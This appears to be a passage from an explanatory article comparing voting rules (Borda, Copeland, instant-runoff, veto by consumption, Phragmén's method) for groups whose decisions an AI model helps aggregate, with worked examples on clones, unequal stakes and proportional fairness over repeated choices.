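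Chooi and colleagues also question whether resistance to clones is desirable here. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that ignores clones treats this as a choice between two options and elects the insult. The veto standard counts all 99 neutral drafts as alternatives, so even a small minority can block the insult.

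This argument depends on the group trusting the source of the drafts. If one member writes the prompt, that member can fill the list with versions of a favored position and weaken everyone else's veto. Merging duplicates is still better for venues or job candidates, where the number of copies doesn't indicate how acceptable an option is.

A group might instead have a model read the opinions and write a compromise. In the same test, this worked nearly as well as Borda when the people were diverse and the model also had their rankings. When everyone was conservative, the model's abortion statements scored 0.28 with only the topic and 0.11 with descriptions of 20 members, compared with 0.001 for veto by consumption. A model's compromise can therefore suit the general public better than the group it was written for.

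### What speaks for each rule

| Situation | Rule | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | Borda or Copeland, which agree | The other two rules tie unless both people have the same favorite |
| A committee that wants majorities to decide | Copeland | It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one |
| Colleagues who trust each other and want a broadly acceptable choice | Borda | It uses every position on every ballot |
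| Members whose agents may misreport | Instant-runoff, or Copeland with instant-runoff as the tie-break | A useful misreport is harder to find while the ballots are secret |
| Anyone can add options | Instant-runoff | Near-copies split the vote less |
| Two serious options and little time | Plurality | Each person answers one question |
| Many drafts of a shared statement | Veto by consumption, or Borda | Both performed well in the common-ground test |

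More than one row may apply. A committee whose members use AI agents and can also propose options has two reasons to choose instant-runoff. If it does, it has to accept that an option most members prefer to the winner may be eliminated early. If nobody on the committee is willing to accept that risk, the committee can close the list of options and use Copeland.

### When none of the four suits

All four rules give every ballot the same weight and allow any listed option to win, but some decisions need limits on the options before anyone votes. In Yang and colleagues' model of a shared assistant, an explicit policy determines which actions are allowed before the assistant weighs the users' interests. For example, a finance manager's spending limit would remove the venues that cost too much. The manager would then rank the remaining venues with the same weight as everyone else, so authority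 over the budget would not give them extra say in choosing among those venues.

Stakes can also be unequal. One colleague may need six hours to reach a venue that the others can reach in ten minutes, and a ranking cannot show this. Ratings can, but they give people a reason to exaggerate. In Du's example, C has the highest total, with 10 to D's 8. If the user making the request rates D at 7 instead of 4, D wins by 11 to 10. The rule based on the lower rating is no safer. D wins under that rule when both people rate honestly, but the other person can make C win by rating everything except C at 0.

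It is better for the assistant to ask for facts the group can check, such as travel times and costs. The colleagues could then reimburse the longest journey or exclude venues beyond a certain distance before they vote. Neither solution requires the assistant to judge whose feelings are stronger.

A rule that is fair for a single decision can shut out the same people every time when it is used repeatedly. In AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), Chandak, Goel and Peters describe five friends who choose an activity each week. Three always approve of going to the movies. If the most popular activity wins every week, the other two never get anything they like.

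One proposal is that a group's influence over a series of decisions should match its size. If 40% of the voters agree on an option in each of three rounds, they are entitled to 40% of three decisions, or 1.2, which rounds down to one. Voters don't have to belong to fixed groups, and the options can change from round to round.

Phragmén's method, which needs no knowledge of future rounds, meets one version of this guarantee. Each decision costs one unit, which the people who approve it share equally in the simplest case, where the camps never change. The method picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest cost per person so far. Suppose that the three friends always want movies and the other two always want an amusement park:

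| Week | Cost per supporter if movies win | Cost per supporter if the park wins | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Movies |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Park |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | Movies |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tie, broken for movies |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | Park |

Movies win three times and the park twice, in proportion to the two camps. When people's preferences overlap, the guarantee is weaker. Enough decisions will each have the approval of someone in the group, but not necessarily the same person each time.

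An assistant that learns one set of preferences for a whole group can recreate the majority problem even without a vote. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers decision rules that score options by weighted features. It reports earlier work in which averaging two groups' weights produced rankings that almost never agreed with the minority's. Suppose 60% of the colleagues give a central location a weight of 1, while the other 40% want to get out of town and give it −1. The average weight is 0.2, so if location is all that matters, the assistant picks the more central venue every time.

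Chandak, Goel and Peters found a similar effect in data from the Moral Machine, a survey about the choices a self-driving car should make in an accident. They treated each country as one voter. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country behaved much like a majority vote in each decision. Separate models for each country, combined by proportional methods, spread satisfaction more evenly and reduced average satisfaction only slightly.

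To use such a method, the assistant has to keep a record of who got their way, and the group should know about the record. Compromise can also be better than taking turns. If the 13 colleagues met for five years and each approved only their first choice, A's supporters would be entitled to two meetings and B's and C's to one each. Seven people would spend two meetings at the venue they rank last, and six people would spend one. Booking C or D every year would send no one to their last choice.
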